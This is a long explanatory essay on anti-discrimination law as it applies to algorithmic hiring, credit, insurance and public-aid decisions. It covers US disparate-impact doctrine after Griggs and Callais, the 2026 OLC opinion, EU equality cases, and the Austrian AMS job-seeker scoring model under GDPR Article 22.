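Duke Power ran a plant in North Carolina where Black employees worked only in the labour department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company already required a high-school diploma for the better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring aptitude tests as well. White employees hired without a diploma before that rule were doing their jobs well. Across the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, an impact ratio of 0.35.

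The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted these requirements to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices and not only at motives. An employer whose test or diploma requirement excludes Black workers must show that the requirement relates to job performance, and Duke Power could not. The Court did not order the company to hire a set number of Black workers, and Burger wrote that Congress had outlawed preferences for "any group, minority or majority".

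Justice Antonin Scalia made the constitutional argument against this doctrine in his concurrence in the New Haven firefighters' case in 2009. He reasoned that if the Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, it must also forbid the government to make employers do so. Disparate-impact law makes employers examine the racial results of their hiring and change their decisions because of them, which he considered discrimination even when the employer is trying to prevent a disparity. The Court had decided the case under Title VII alone, so in his view it had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to face the conflict.

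Scalia considered whether disparate impact could be justified as a way to expose employers who hide deliberate discrimination. He doubted that the statute could be read this way, because it gives no defence to an employer who acted in good faith, and perhaps none even to one whose hiring standards were also entirely reasonable.

### Louisiana v. Callais

The Supreme Court did something similar with voting rights in *Louisiana v. Callais*. In 1980 four justices read the Voting Rights Act as covering only intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 with a test based on results. Lower courts applying that test found that a Louisiana map with one majority-Black congressional district probably diluted Black votes. The state drew a second such district in response, and a group of non-Black voters sued.

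In April 2026 the Court sided with those voters. Under its new reading, the Act creates liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. A plaintiff must also offer an alternative map that meets the state's lawful aims just as well. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had substituted its preferred purpose test for the effects test Congress enacted.

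Banks and colleagues call the 1982 amendment perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects. If even that amendment could not justify race-conscious action, they see no obvious reason why employment law would. They expect the Court either to strike down disparate-impact provisions or, as in *Callais*, to reinterpret them as requiring intentional discrimination.

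The remedies, though, give a reason to treat the two areas differently. A state that has diluted Black votes usually has to draw a district with enough Black voters, which requires mapmakers to sort people by race. An employer in Duke Power's position, by contrast, can comply by dropping a requirement for everyone. *Callais* is therefore a better precedent against court orders that set racial targets than against the rule in *Griggs*.

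### The three corrections of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel did not accept such a distinction in its Title VII opinion of 9 June. It argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will turn to quotas. It also relies on a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact liability but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical gap alone were enough to establish liability. To avoid those questions, it proposes to correct how Title VII is read at each of the three stages of a case.

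| Stage | The statute since 1991 | The office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The plaintiff must also set out facts showing the causal link from the start of the case |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose |
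| Alternative | The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses a practice with less impact | The plaintiff proves that the alternative works equally well, taking cost into account |

The office changes the requirements for proving causation least. The statute already requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice, but it lets them challenge a whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Someone rejected by a model that combines hundreds of variables could try to use that exception.

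The change to justification goes furthest. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Yet Duke Power failed to justify an aptitude test and a diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The office replies that the plant's segregated jobs and the date it introduced the tests indicated at least a serious risk of deliberate discrimination. The Court's reasoning did not depend on that risk, though it may explain the result.

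A presumption in the employer's favour is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, which puts the burden of proof on the employer. The office cites Scalia for the idea that disparate impact can help detect hidden intent. To use disparate impact this way, the office has to read into Title VII something close to the defence that Scalia thought was missing.

When the office quotes the statute on alternatives, it inserts the words "an equally effective" in brackets. It takes the rule about cost from *Wards Cove*, the 1989 decision that led Congress to change the law in 1991. Congress told courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The office can answer that *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion, but only four justices had joined that part of the 1988 opinion.

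Under this reading, an employer could keep its AI hiring model even if a plaintiff's expert found one with a much smaller gap and slightly more errors. Even if the two models seemed equally accurate, a reasonable doubt about cost or performance would defeat the claim.

The office also condemns the EEOC's guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and the detailed studies the agency expects employers to use to validate their tests. It counts 34 items an employer must document for one common kind of study. But it insists that white and male workers can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else. It leaves age discrimination aside because the Constitution gives age much less protection than race. It also accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination.

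### What the opinion cannot change

Banks and colleagues stress that the opinion does not bind courts and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 statute. It does guide the executive branch, including the EEOC, which had already told its staff in September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. A worker must still file a charge with the agency before suing under Title VII. If the agency declines to pursue the charge, it issues a notice of the right to sue, and the worker can take the employer to court at their own expense.

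Private lawsuits are a weaker check on hiring models than public enforcement. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a model treated other applicants, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records before going to court. Banks and colleagues also note that few people bring disparate-impact cases today.

Richard Primus, a law professor at the University of Michigan, considered the constitutional question before Scalia raised it. In a 2003 article, *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, he concluded that the Equal Protection Clause does not forbid disparate-impact laws. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the article several times, including for the description of the doctrine as an "evidentiary device", but reaches the opposite conclusion about the law as the EEOC applies it.

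In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), Primus set out three ways to read the decision in the firefighters' case. The Court might have meant that any step an employer takes to cure a disparity is race-based and needs a special justification, which would endanger the whole disparate impact doctrine. It might have meant that courts may order such steps but employers may not take them on their own. Or it might have objected because New Haven's remedy harmed particular, visible people who had studied for an exam and lost the benefit. On this last reading, which Primus favoured, most of the doctrine survives, because an employer that changes a test before anyone takes it creates no such victims.

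Primus wrote long before *Callais*, and his preferred reading now looks optimistic. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, whether or not anyone can identify the people it disadvantages. Banks and colleagues think courts might agree, even when an employer only retrains its screening model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap.

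### The federal retreat and the states

The Office of Legal Counsel was carrying out a policy that President Donald Trump had set in April 2025. In Executive Order 14281, he told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", give its enforcement low priority and reconsider existing cases and settlements. He also asked them to explore whether federal law could override state protections. A second order, in December 2025, singled out Colorado's AI law and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

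Other agencies followed. The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in April 2026. The Transportation Department announced on 10 June that it was rescinding its own rule on disparate impact, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

The FTC's policy statement, issued on 7 August, covered credit law and the commission's general power to act against unfair business practices, which the commission had previously used to bring "unfair discrimination" claims. It will now use that power only for consumer protection, though it will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. Its reasoning was similar to the Justice Department's. It said that "almost any conceivable policy or practice" affects groups differently, so the doctrine would give it authority with no apparent limit. *Griggs*, however, had limited the doctrine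 by letting employers justify their practices.

A later president could reverse the executive orders and resume enforcement. A Supreme Court decision based on the Constitution would be much harder to undo and would also restrict Congress and the states.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's civil-rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and employers there can cite their bias testing when defending a claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 for housing, lending, employment and other fields. An employer that hires nationwide may therefore have to justify a disparity in New Jersey even if no federal agency would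 investigate it.

### Dropping a criterion or adding a weight

The source of a disparity partly determines whether disparate-impact law requires group-sensitive weighting. Suppose an employer has 180 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Its agent first rejects anyone who has moved house more than once in five years, a rule left over from an old application form. It then ranks the rest by a skills test.

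| Selection method | Group A hired | Group B hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address rule, then skills test | 135 (22.5%) | 45 (11.25%) | 0.50 |
| Skills test alone | 120 (20%) | 60 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Skills test, with three places moved to B | 117 (19.5%) | 63 (15.75%) | 0.81 |

The address rule has nothing to do with performance in these jobs. When the employer drops it, group B gains 15 places, but no applicant's group affects their score. Frequent movers in group A can now compete too. *Griggs* requires this kind of change, and even the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower doctrine would cover a requirement that is truly arbitrary.

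The ratio after that is 0.75, still below four-fifths. If the skills test measures what the job requires and nobody can identify a suitable alternative, the employer has complied with Title VII and may leave the remaining gap. It may not shift the last three places to members of B by adding points to their scores, because of the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores. Under another section of Title VII, nothing in the statute requires preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

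Scalia's argument is therefore wrong about what the law generally requires, but it has some force as a prediction of what employers might do. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may have to pay for a validation study and then defend it in court. Moving three places away from A would take the ratio past the threshold and cost almost nothing, and the three people who lost their jobs would probably never find out.

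Cheaper ways to prove that a test is valid would reduce that temptation, and so would the office's lenient standard of justification. But the lenient standard would also protect bad criteria. The employer might defend its address rule by saying that people who move often are more likely to quit. That plausible explanation could be enough under the office's reading, whereas *Griggs* would require the employer to produce evidence for it.

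The distinction is less clear for a model that has learned its own criteria. It uses variables because they predicted something in the training data, so few of them will be as useless as the address rule. Banks and colleagues argue that this reverses an assumption of the civil-rights era, when removing a barrier often made selection both fairer and more accurate. If past inequality has made two groups differ in ways that affect the predicted outcome, a more accurate model may produce a larger gap between them. They also cite a 2021 study by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues, which found that reducing disparities can reduce accuracy only negligibly in practice.

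Removing one variable may also achieve little, because the model can reconstruct it from others. The employer therefore has to compare results by group to see whether the change worked, though it does not have to give any applicant a bonus for group membership.

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, if that employer finds an equally effective model with a smaller gap and refuses to adopt it, the refusal can support an inference that it meant to discriminate. But the employer also discriminates, by the office's definition, if it adopts the model in order to change the racial balance.

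## Sex and origin as factors under EU equality law

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices for the same policy because sex helped predict their costs. In 2004 the EU adopted a directive (a law that each member state must write into its own legislation) on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. It required member states to end sex-based insurance prices by December 2007, but let them exempt insurance in which sex was a determining factor in the risk, if accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

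In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had argued that men and women were not in comparable situations, because insurers group people by statistical risk, which can differ by sex. The Court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive was meant to give both sexes the same premiums and benefits, so the EU legislature had treated them as comparable. The Court held that an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose.

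The Court did not hold that accurate statistics about sex can never justify a different price. Its adviser in the case, Kokott (2010), accepted in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* that the Council could have left insurance out of the directive. But she went further than the Court on the substance, objecting to the use of sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Life expectancy depends heavily on people's habits and their economic and social conditions, which an insurer ignores if it looks only at sex. All six governments in the case, the Council and the European Commission disagreed with her. The Commission had opposed such exemptions in its original proposal, and Kokott noted that it could not plausibly explain why it had changed its mind.

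### What insurers may still use

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still allow insurers to use a factor that correlates with sex, but only if it is a true risk factor in its own right. A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men drive more powerful cars, but it may not set prices by the driver's height or weight.

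Suppose 1,000 men cost an insurer €600 each per year on average and 1,000 women cost €400. The insurer can no longer set prices by sex, but it could charge everyone €500. Suppose it then finds that drivers of powerful cars cost €750 and other drivers €350, whatever their sex, and that 625 of the men and 125 of the women drive powerful cars. If it sets prices by engine power, men pay €600 on average and women €400, as they would if prices were set by sex, but a woman with a powerful car pays the same as a man with one. Body weight would presumably fail the Commission's test because it predicts claims only by revealing the driver's sex. Fagan's statistical check for proxies, which adds the protected attribute to the model, would also distinguish engine power from body weight.

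Insurers may also still collect data about sex. They can use it to calculate their reserves, and they need it to interpret some medical facts, such as a family history of breast cancer, which implies different risks for men and women. The rule applies only when sex changes an individual's premium or benefits. The Commission also thought that the ruling did not affect occupational pensions, because a separate directive allows different benefits for men and women where actuarial data justify them. A European employer may therefore be able to do something close to what the US Supreme Court forbade when it ruled against the pension plan that charged women more.

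### A credit score without the applicant's finances

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online (AlgorithmWatch, *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*). The company gave applicants points for sex, age, native language and place of residence. According to Equinet (2018), the network of European equality bodies, it relied on this information and never assessed the man's own ability to pay.

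Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order, as Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports.

Most of that result came from Finnish law, because the EU directives prohibit discrimination in lending only on grounds of sex and racial or ethnic origin. A lender in a country that had adopted just the EU minimum would have had to remove the points for sex but could probably have kept those for age. It is less clear whether it could have kept the points for language, because the Court of Justice counts a common language among the features that mark an ethnic group.

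Every credit score relies on generalisations from other people. A missed payment lowers a person's score only because other people who missed payments later defaulted. But a missed payment is at least something the applicant did, whereas Svea Ekonomi judged him by what other men, other Finnish speakers and his neighbours had done. The tribunal's demand for an individual assessment is easiest to understand as a demand to judge applicants by what they themselves have done, since a ban on generalising would rule out statistical scoring.

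### Listed exceptions in place of a general defence

Direct discrimination has no general defence in EU law because the legislature has decided in advance which reasons count. A company cannot add to the list by showing that its model is accurate. The main exceptions are:

- a characteristic that a job genuinely requires
- loyalty to the ethos of a religious employer, within limits
- differences by age that serve a legitimate employment or labour-market aim
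- goods or services for one sex, if a legitimate aim justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary
- positive action, the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group in order to achieve equality in practice.

Age has the widest exception, but the Court still examines its use closely. Italy set a maximum age of 30 for recruiting police commissioners. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Court held in 2022 that the limit was unlawful if the work required no particular physical capacities. Even if the work did require them, a fitness test might achieve the same aim with less harm. The same objection would apply to an agent ranking recruits if it marked down older applicants when it could have used their fitness results.

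Which attributes a developer has to worry about depends on what the agent hands out.

| Field | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and vocational training | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Goods and services, including housing | Covered | Covered, except media and advertising content | Not covered |
| Education other than vocational training | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
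| Social protection, including health care | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |

In 2008 the Commission proposed filling most of the gaps in the last column. The Council has blocked the proposal since then, and in July 2025 the Commission decided not to withdraw it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission keeps ‘anti-discrimination’ directive on agenda*.

The directives on race and employment also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination in itself. Twenty-two member states report that their ban covers implicit instructions, such as an expressed preference. It isn't settled whether a prompt telling an agent to avoid applicants over 50 counts as an instruction to discriminate, because lawmakers had instructions to people in mind. Courts have had little chance to develop the rule, since a study cited by the Commission found 23 cases across the EU between 2002 and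 2025.

### Kalanke, Marschall and Abrahamsson

EU law generally permits positive action without requiring it. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a department store did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept many women from qualifying. Member states may do more, within limits set by the Court. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) traces those limits.

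Eckhard Kalanke and a female colleague were equally qualified for a post as section manager in the German city of Bremen. She got the job because women were under-represented at that pay level. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court held that Bremen could not give women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it upheld another German state's rule preferring equally qualified women, because that rule had a saving clause that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. The Court accepted that equally qualified women often have worse chances because employers hold stereotypes about women's careers.

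*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule under which a university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court rejected it.

Under these cases, employers may favour the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, provided they assess each candidate individually and the preference can be overridden. They may not apply the preference automatically or use it to choose a candidate over someone better qualified. The Court has been more lenient about training and outreach. In *Badeck* (2000) it allowed minimum percentages of women based on women's share of graduates and students in each discipline, though again without automatic preference.

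For company boards, the EU has turned this permission into a duty. A 2022 directive sets large listed companies a target of filling 40% of non-executive directorships, or 33% of all directorships, with members of the under-represented sex. A company that misses the target must choose the candidate of that sex when candidates are equally qualified, unless weightier reasons favour the other candidate.

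### Could an agent follow the rule?

Suppose a hiring model scores a woman at 0.90 and a man at 0.92. Weerts and colleagues doubt that judges could easily tell from such scores whether the candidates are equally qualified, because a precise number looks more certain than it is. They suggest that a developer could treat candidates as equal if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05.

The developer would need to justify the 0.05 threshold, and could do so by pointing to measurement error. If repeated assessments of the same person vary with a standard error of 0.018, the difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 0.018 × √2, or about 0.025. A gap of less than 0.05 is then within two standard errors and could easily be noise. But under this method, 0.90 ties with 0.94 and 0.94 ties with 0.98, yet 0.90 does not tie with 0.98. Fixed bands avoid this inconsistency, but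 a boundary at 0.95 would separate someone who scored 0.949 from someone who scored 0.951.

The saving clause is harder to implement in code. Code that always picks the woman within a band has the same flaw as Bremen's rule, and Weerts and colleagues expect courts to strike down automatic adjustments of this kind. They add that human review helps only if it is effective.

An agent built on a language model is less rigid than a threshold because it could read that the man had spent years caring for a disabled child and set the preference aside. The Court asks for an objective assessment of each candidate's personal situation, but in the 1990s it had no reason to say whether a machine could carry one out. An employer that wanted to rely on its agent would at least have to show that the override works. It could add such circumstances to test files and count how often the decision changes. If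 the agent applied the preference in all 500 files, a court would have good reason to call it automatic, regardless of the prompt's wording. EU rules on automated decisions may require human involvement in any case.

### The tie-break applied to 200 grants

In the example of the city with 200 relief grants, ranking by need gives A 150 grants and B 50. If the city were in the EU and A and B were ethnic groups, it would first need national legislation that authorises positive action in public aid. It would also be extending cases about sex and jobs to ethnicity and public aid.

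Suppose the need scores clearly place 184 people above the rest, 138 from A and 46 from B. Another 40 people, 26 from A and 14 from B, compete for the last 16 grants, with scores too close to separate. The raw ranking would give 12 of those grants to A and 4 to B.

| Rule for the last 16 grants | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | 150 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 |
| Preference for B in every tie | 140 (23.3%) | 60 (15%) | 0.64 |
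| The same preference, with two overrides | 142 (23.7%) | 58 (14.5%) | 0.61 |

The preference in the middle row is unlawful if nobody can depart from it. In the last row, a caseworker reads the 40 files and finds that two members of A are about to be evicted, so those two keep their grants.

The tie-break cannot give B the 70 grants the city wanted. To reach that number, the city would have to widen the band until it contained 24 members of B. It would then be treating people with measurably different needs as equal, which is the fault the Court found in *Abrahamsson*. A European city can still do more than an American one, which could lawfully use race, even to break ties, only if it met strict scrutiny.

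### Electricity meters in a Roma district

*CHEZ* (2015) did much to shape the EU rules on proxies. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted the meters on poles six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it mounted them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained.

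The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. She did not need a family tie or other close relationship with them. The Commission reports that a few member states may still require such a relationship.

The Court left it to the Bulgarian authorities to decide whether the discrimination was direct, which it would be if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The company had blamed Roma for most of the tampering without producing evidence, which suggested that it was acting on a stereotype. If the discrimination was only indirect, the company would have to show that no less humiliating measure could protect its network.

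A relief agent could make a similar mistake with addresses. If it learned to deduct points from applicants on the north side of the city, where most people belong to B, a member of A who lived there could challenge the deduction too.

It is less clear whether that would be direct or indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ* the answer depended on the company's reasons, but a model that finds a pattern in past data has no reasons to examine, and its developer may not know that the pattern exists. The Commission discusses proxies mainly as indirect discrimination, but acknowledges that algorithmic cases can be difficult to classify. Evidence that the address predicts need would help the city only if the deduction counts as indirect discrimination.

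In December 2025 the Court ruled in *Slagelse* that a criterion can be based on ethnic origin without singling out one ethnic group. The case concerned a Danish housing law that referred to "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", a group that covers many ethnic origins. The Court also allowed courts to take nationality and country of birth into account alongside other factors. A developer therefore cannot assume that grouping countries of birth into regions makes the variable neutral.

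### Was the untreated model neutral?

If every correction for group differences counts as positive action, few will be lawful under the rule from *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*. The law professor Philipp Hacker and others have compared group fairness measures to quotas. Weerts and colleagues think that treating corrections as positive action often misclassifies them, because it assumes that the model was neutral before the correction.

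In the earlier example, a company's supervisors rated 300 of 600 employees in group A as good, but only 100 of 400 in group B. Suppose the company has 400 jobs and 1,000 applicants with the same make-up, and it adjusts its model to select 40% of each group. Group A then gets 240 jobs and group B gets 160.

If the ratings were accurate, the pool contains 300 good applicants from A and 100 from B. The adjustment then rejects at least 60 good applicants from A and hires at least 60 weaker ones from B, which the Court would be unlikely to allow. But if the supervisors were prejudiced, and 240 people in A and 160 in B are in fact good, the adjusted numbers are correct and the original model would have rejected good applicants from B. Weerts and colleagues argue that in this second case the company is avoiding discrimination and doesn't need to justify the adjustment under the rules on positive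 action. Kim makes a similar argument about US law.

The company cannot tell from its own data which set of facts is true. Weerts and colleagues would look for outside evidence. For example, a hospital that uses past spending to predict patients' needs can compare that spending with the number of chronic conditions each patient has. The researchers prefer fixing the measurement to equalising the results, because an equal selection rate may overcorrect and become positive action. Even if a total of 160 is justified, the company cannot tell from it which members of B the supervisors underrated.

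They extend the argument from data to models and decisions. A model may be less accurate for a minority because it was trained on fewer examples from that group. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as others. In 2023 the institute replied that the adjustment was not preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. A decision can disadvantage a group even when the model is accurate. For example, a clinic may predict which patients will miss appointments and double-book their slots. If one group misses more appointments, more of its slots are double-booked, so even its punctual members wait longer. A different scheduling rule can shrink that gap at a similar cost.

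The argument about data is the most persuasive, because correcting an error gives nobody an advantage that they lack on the merits. The argument is weaker when it extends from errors in data to inequality in society. Weerts and colleagues also maintain that existing social inequality is not a neutral baseline, so the line between preventing discrimination and positive action is artificial. A court that accepted this would largely abandon *Abrahamsson*, since Sweden could have described its preference for women as a correction of past inequality. The man who lost the professorship would reply that the university had measured his qualifications correctly. Weerts and colleagues still expect a model that adds points to a person's score simply for belonging to a group to violate equal treatment, even if it makes the score more accurate.

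### Why the tests resist automation

According to a 2023 paper by Weerts and colleagues, Sandra Wachter and her co-authors think it is impossible to program the legal test into an agent, because EU discrimination law depends so much on context. The law has no equivalent of the US four-fifths rule. A claimant has to raise a reasonable suspicion, with or without statistics, that a rule disadvantages a protected group. Judges then decide whom to compare, how large a disadvantage matters and whether the rule's aim justifies it.

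Wachter and her co-authors propose a statistic, conditional demographic disparity, that could inform those decisions. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the original split of the grants, B makes up 350 of the 800 people rejected (44%) and 50 of the 200 accepted (25%), so there is a disparity.

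Now suppose the city separates households with children from those without.

| Households | Group A funded | Group B funded |
|---|---|---|
| With children | 132 of 240 (55%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Without children | 18 of 360 (5%) | 17 of 340 (5%) |

The disparity disappears because members of A more often have children and the agent favours families. Whether this clears the city of discrimination depends on whether having children is a fair measure of need, which can't be determined from the statistic. An agent free to choose its own categories could probably find some that make almost any disparity disappear.

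Elsewhere Wachter and her co-authors take a stricter position. They argue that in fields such as employment, where discrimination is pervasive and well documented, a company's failure to correct its model should be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The burden of proof would then shift to the company.

### How algorithmic cases fare now

The European Commission stated in July 2026 that the race and employment directives apply to AI systems as they do to people. Very few cases have tested this. In the Commission's survey of member states covering 2021 to 2025, only the Netherlands reported algorithmic discrimination that a court or equality body had dealt with. The governments reported almost no experience of testing systems for bias, and some said such testing was not always possible.

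Only 5% to 11% of people who experience discrimination of any kind report it, and victims may not realise that an algorithm has discriminated against them. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. But 14 member states described significant obstacles in applying this rule, often because courts and lawyers don't understand it. Only Austria has special rules that make algorithmic discrimination easier to prove.

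New directives should strengthen equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. Member states had until June 2026 to give these bodies at least one way to take part in court proceedings, such as suing in their own name or on behalf of victims. The AI Act will also let designated bodies request documents about high-risk systems. But when the Commission consulted equality bodies in 2025, almost none, with the notable exception of Finland's, felt equipped to assess an automated system.

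Equality bodies have one method that suits AI agents, called situation testing. Two people who differ only in a protected characteristic apply for the same flat or job, and investigators compare the replies. Sixteen member states accept the results as evidence, and half of the equality bodies surveyed use this method or a similar one. Sending an agent the same application once under a Dutch name and once under a Moroccan name would take a few minutes, whereas tests on landlords and employers need trained actors or carefully matched letters.

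## Austria's scoring of job seekers and EU rules on automated decisions

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a statistical model to help it ration training courses and other support. The model estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups. The AMS planned to use it nationwide from January 2021, but the country's data-protection authority banned it before then.

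People went into the high group if the model gave them more than a 66% chance of at least three months' unsubsidised work within seven months. They went into the low group if it gave them less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else went into the medium group. An employee would confirm or correct every prediction, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). The AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly, so it would offer them fewer support measures. It would give the medium group regular support and refer the low group to another facility. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes this as a plan to focus support on the medium group and offer the other two only limited help.

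### The published weights

In 2018 the model's builders, Jürgen Holl, Günter Kernbeiß and Michael Wagner-Pinter, published the weights for one version of the short-term forecast. The model starts from 0.10, adds a weight for each of a person's characteristics, and converts the total *x* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x).

| Characteristic | Weight | Effect on the odds of finding work |
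|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 | −13% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −12% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | −50% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | −49% |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 | −14% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | +17% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | −5% |
| One earlier registration as a job seeker in four years | +0.65 | +92% |

The list of inputs in *Information That Matters* (2024) confirms that the model counted care duties only for women. A mother raising children alone lost 0.15 for her care duties and 0.14 for her sex, while a father in the same position lost nothing.

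A hypothetical man and woman are both Austrian, under 30 and without qualifications beyond compulsory schooling. Both worked in services for most of the past four years, live in a region with good job prospects and have registered as job seekers once before, briefly and without taking a course. His total is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which gives a probability of 67.9%. Hers is 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61, which gives 64.8%. If she also has care duties, her total falls to 0.46 and her probability to 61.3%.

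He is in the high group and she is in the medium group, so her lower score brings her more support. The AMS used a separate long-term forecast near the lower boundary. If that forecast also deducted 0.14 from women, a woman near that boundary would get less support because of the deduction.

| Position | Man | Woman | Effect of her lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the upper boundary | 67.9%, high | 64.8%, medium | Regular support, where he gets less |
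| Near the lower boundary | 26.5%, medium | 23.9%, low | A referral elsewhere, where he gets regular support |

Two job seekers who differ only in sex would get the same support, despite their different scores, if both scores were far from either boundary. Whether the weight for sex works as a bonus or a penalty therefore depends on where a person's score falls and what support each group receives.

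### A description of the market or a rule for help

The AMS defended the weights as a description of the labour market. Women, older people and people with health problems had found work less often, so an accurate forecast had to reflect that. Deleting sex from the model would not have made employers treat women better. *On the Impact of Explanations* adds that the biases would in theory have directed more support to disadvantaged people.

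Critics replied that the model used past disadvantage to decide who deserved help. The mathematician Paola Lopez argued in 2019 that it reinforced inequality, especially for people with several disadvantages at once. The next year Doris Allhutter and colleagues linked it to pressure on the AMS to save money. A woman over 50 with a health impairment starts with deductions totaling 1.51 that she can do nothing to remove. If employers discriminated against women like her in the past, the AMS would use the results of that discrimination to judge her a poor candidate for a course.

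The defence justifies the forecast but not the allocation. The model predicted who would find work, not how much a course would improve anyone's chances. Suppose a course would raise one person's chance from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first person would benefit four times as much, but a policy that favours the medium group would give the place to the second. The AMS could have justified its plan with separate evidence that support achieves little for people with low scores, since the scores didn't measure the effect of support.

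A public employment service can instead use a similar forecast to help people with poor job prospects sooner. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* reports that the service in Flanders has used risk scores only to decide whom its staff contact first, starting with the people at highest risk of staying unemployed.

The AMS's plan could also have changed the data it would later use to judge the model. If people in the low group get less support and then find fewer jobs, a model trained on these outcomes will give people like them even lower scores. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* therefore proposes judging such a policy by its effect on later inequality in the labour market. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (2022) simulates support policies with and without group membership as an input, and concludes that their long-term effects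 depend on how the labour market works.

### From the 2020 ban to the SCHUFA judgment

The legal dispute was about data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

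On 19 August 2020, Austria's data-protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the model. It held that the general law on the employment service did not authorise this kind of profiling, and it doubted that busy advisers would depart from the scores. In December, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, mainly because advisers still made the final decision. Netzpolitik.org reported that the model could be used nationwide from the spring, but the authority appealed and the AMS held off on using it.

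While Austria's Supreme Administrative Court was considering the appeal, the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

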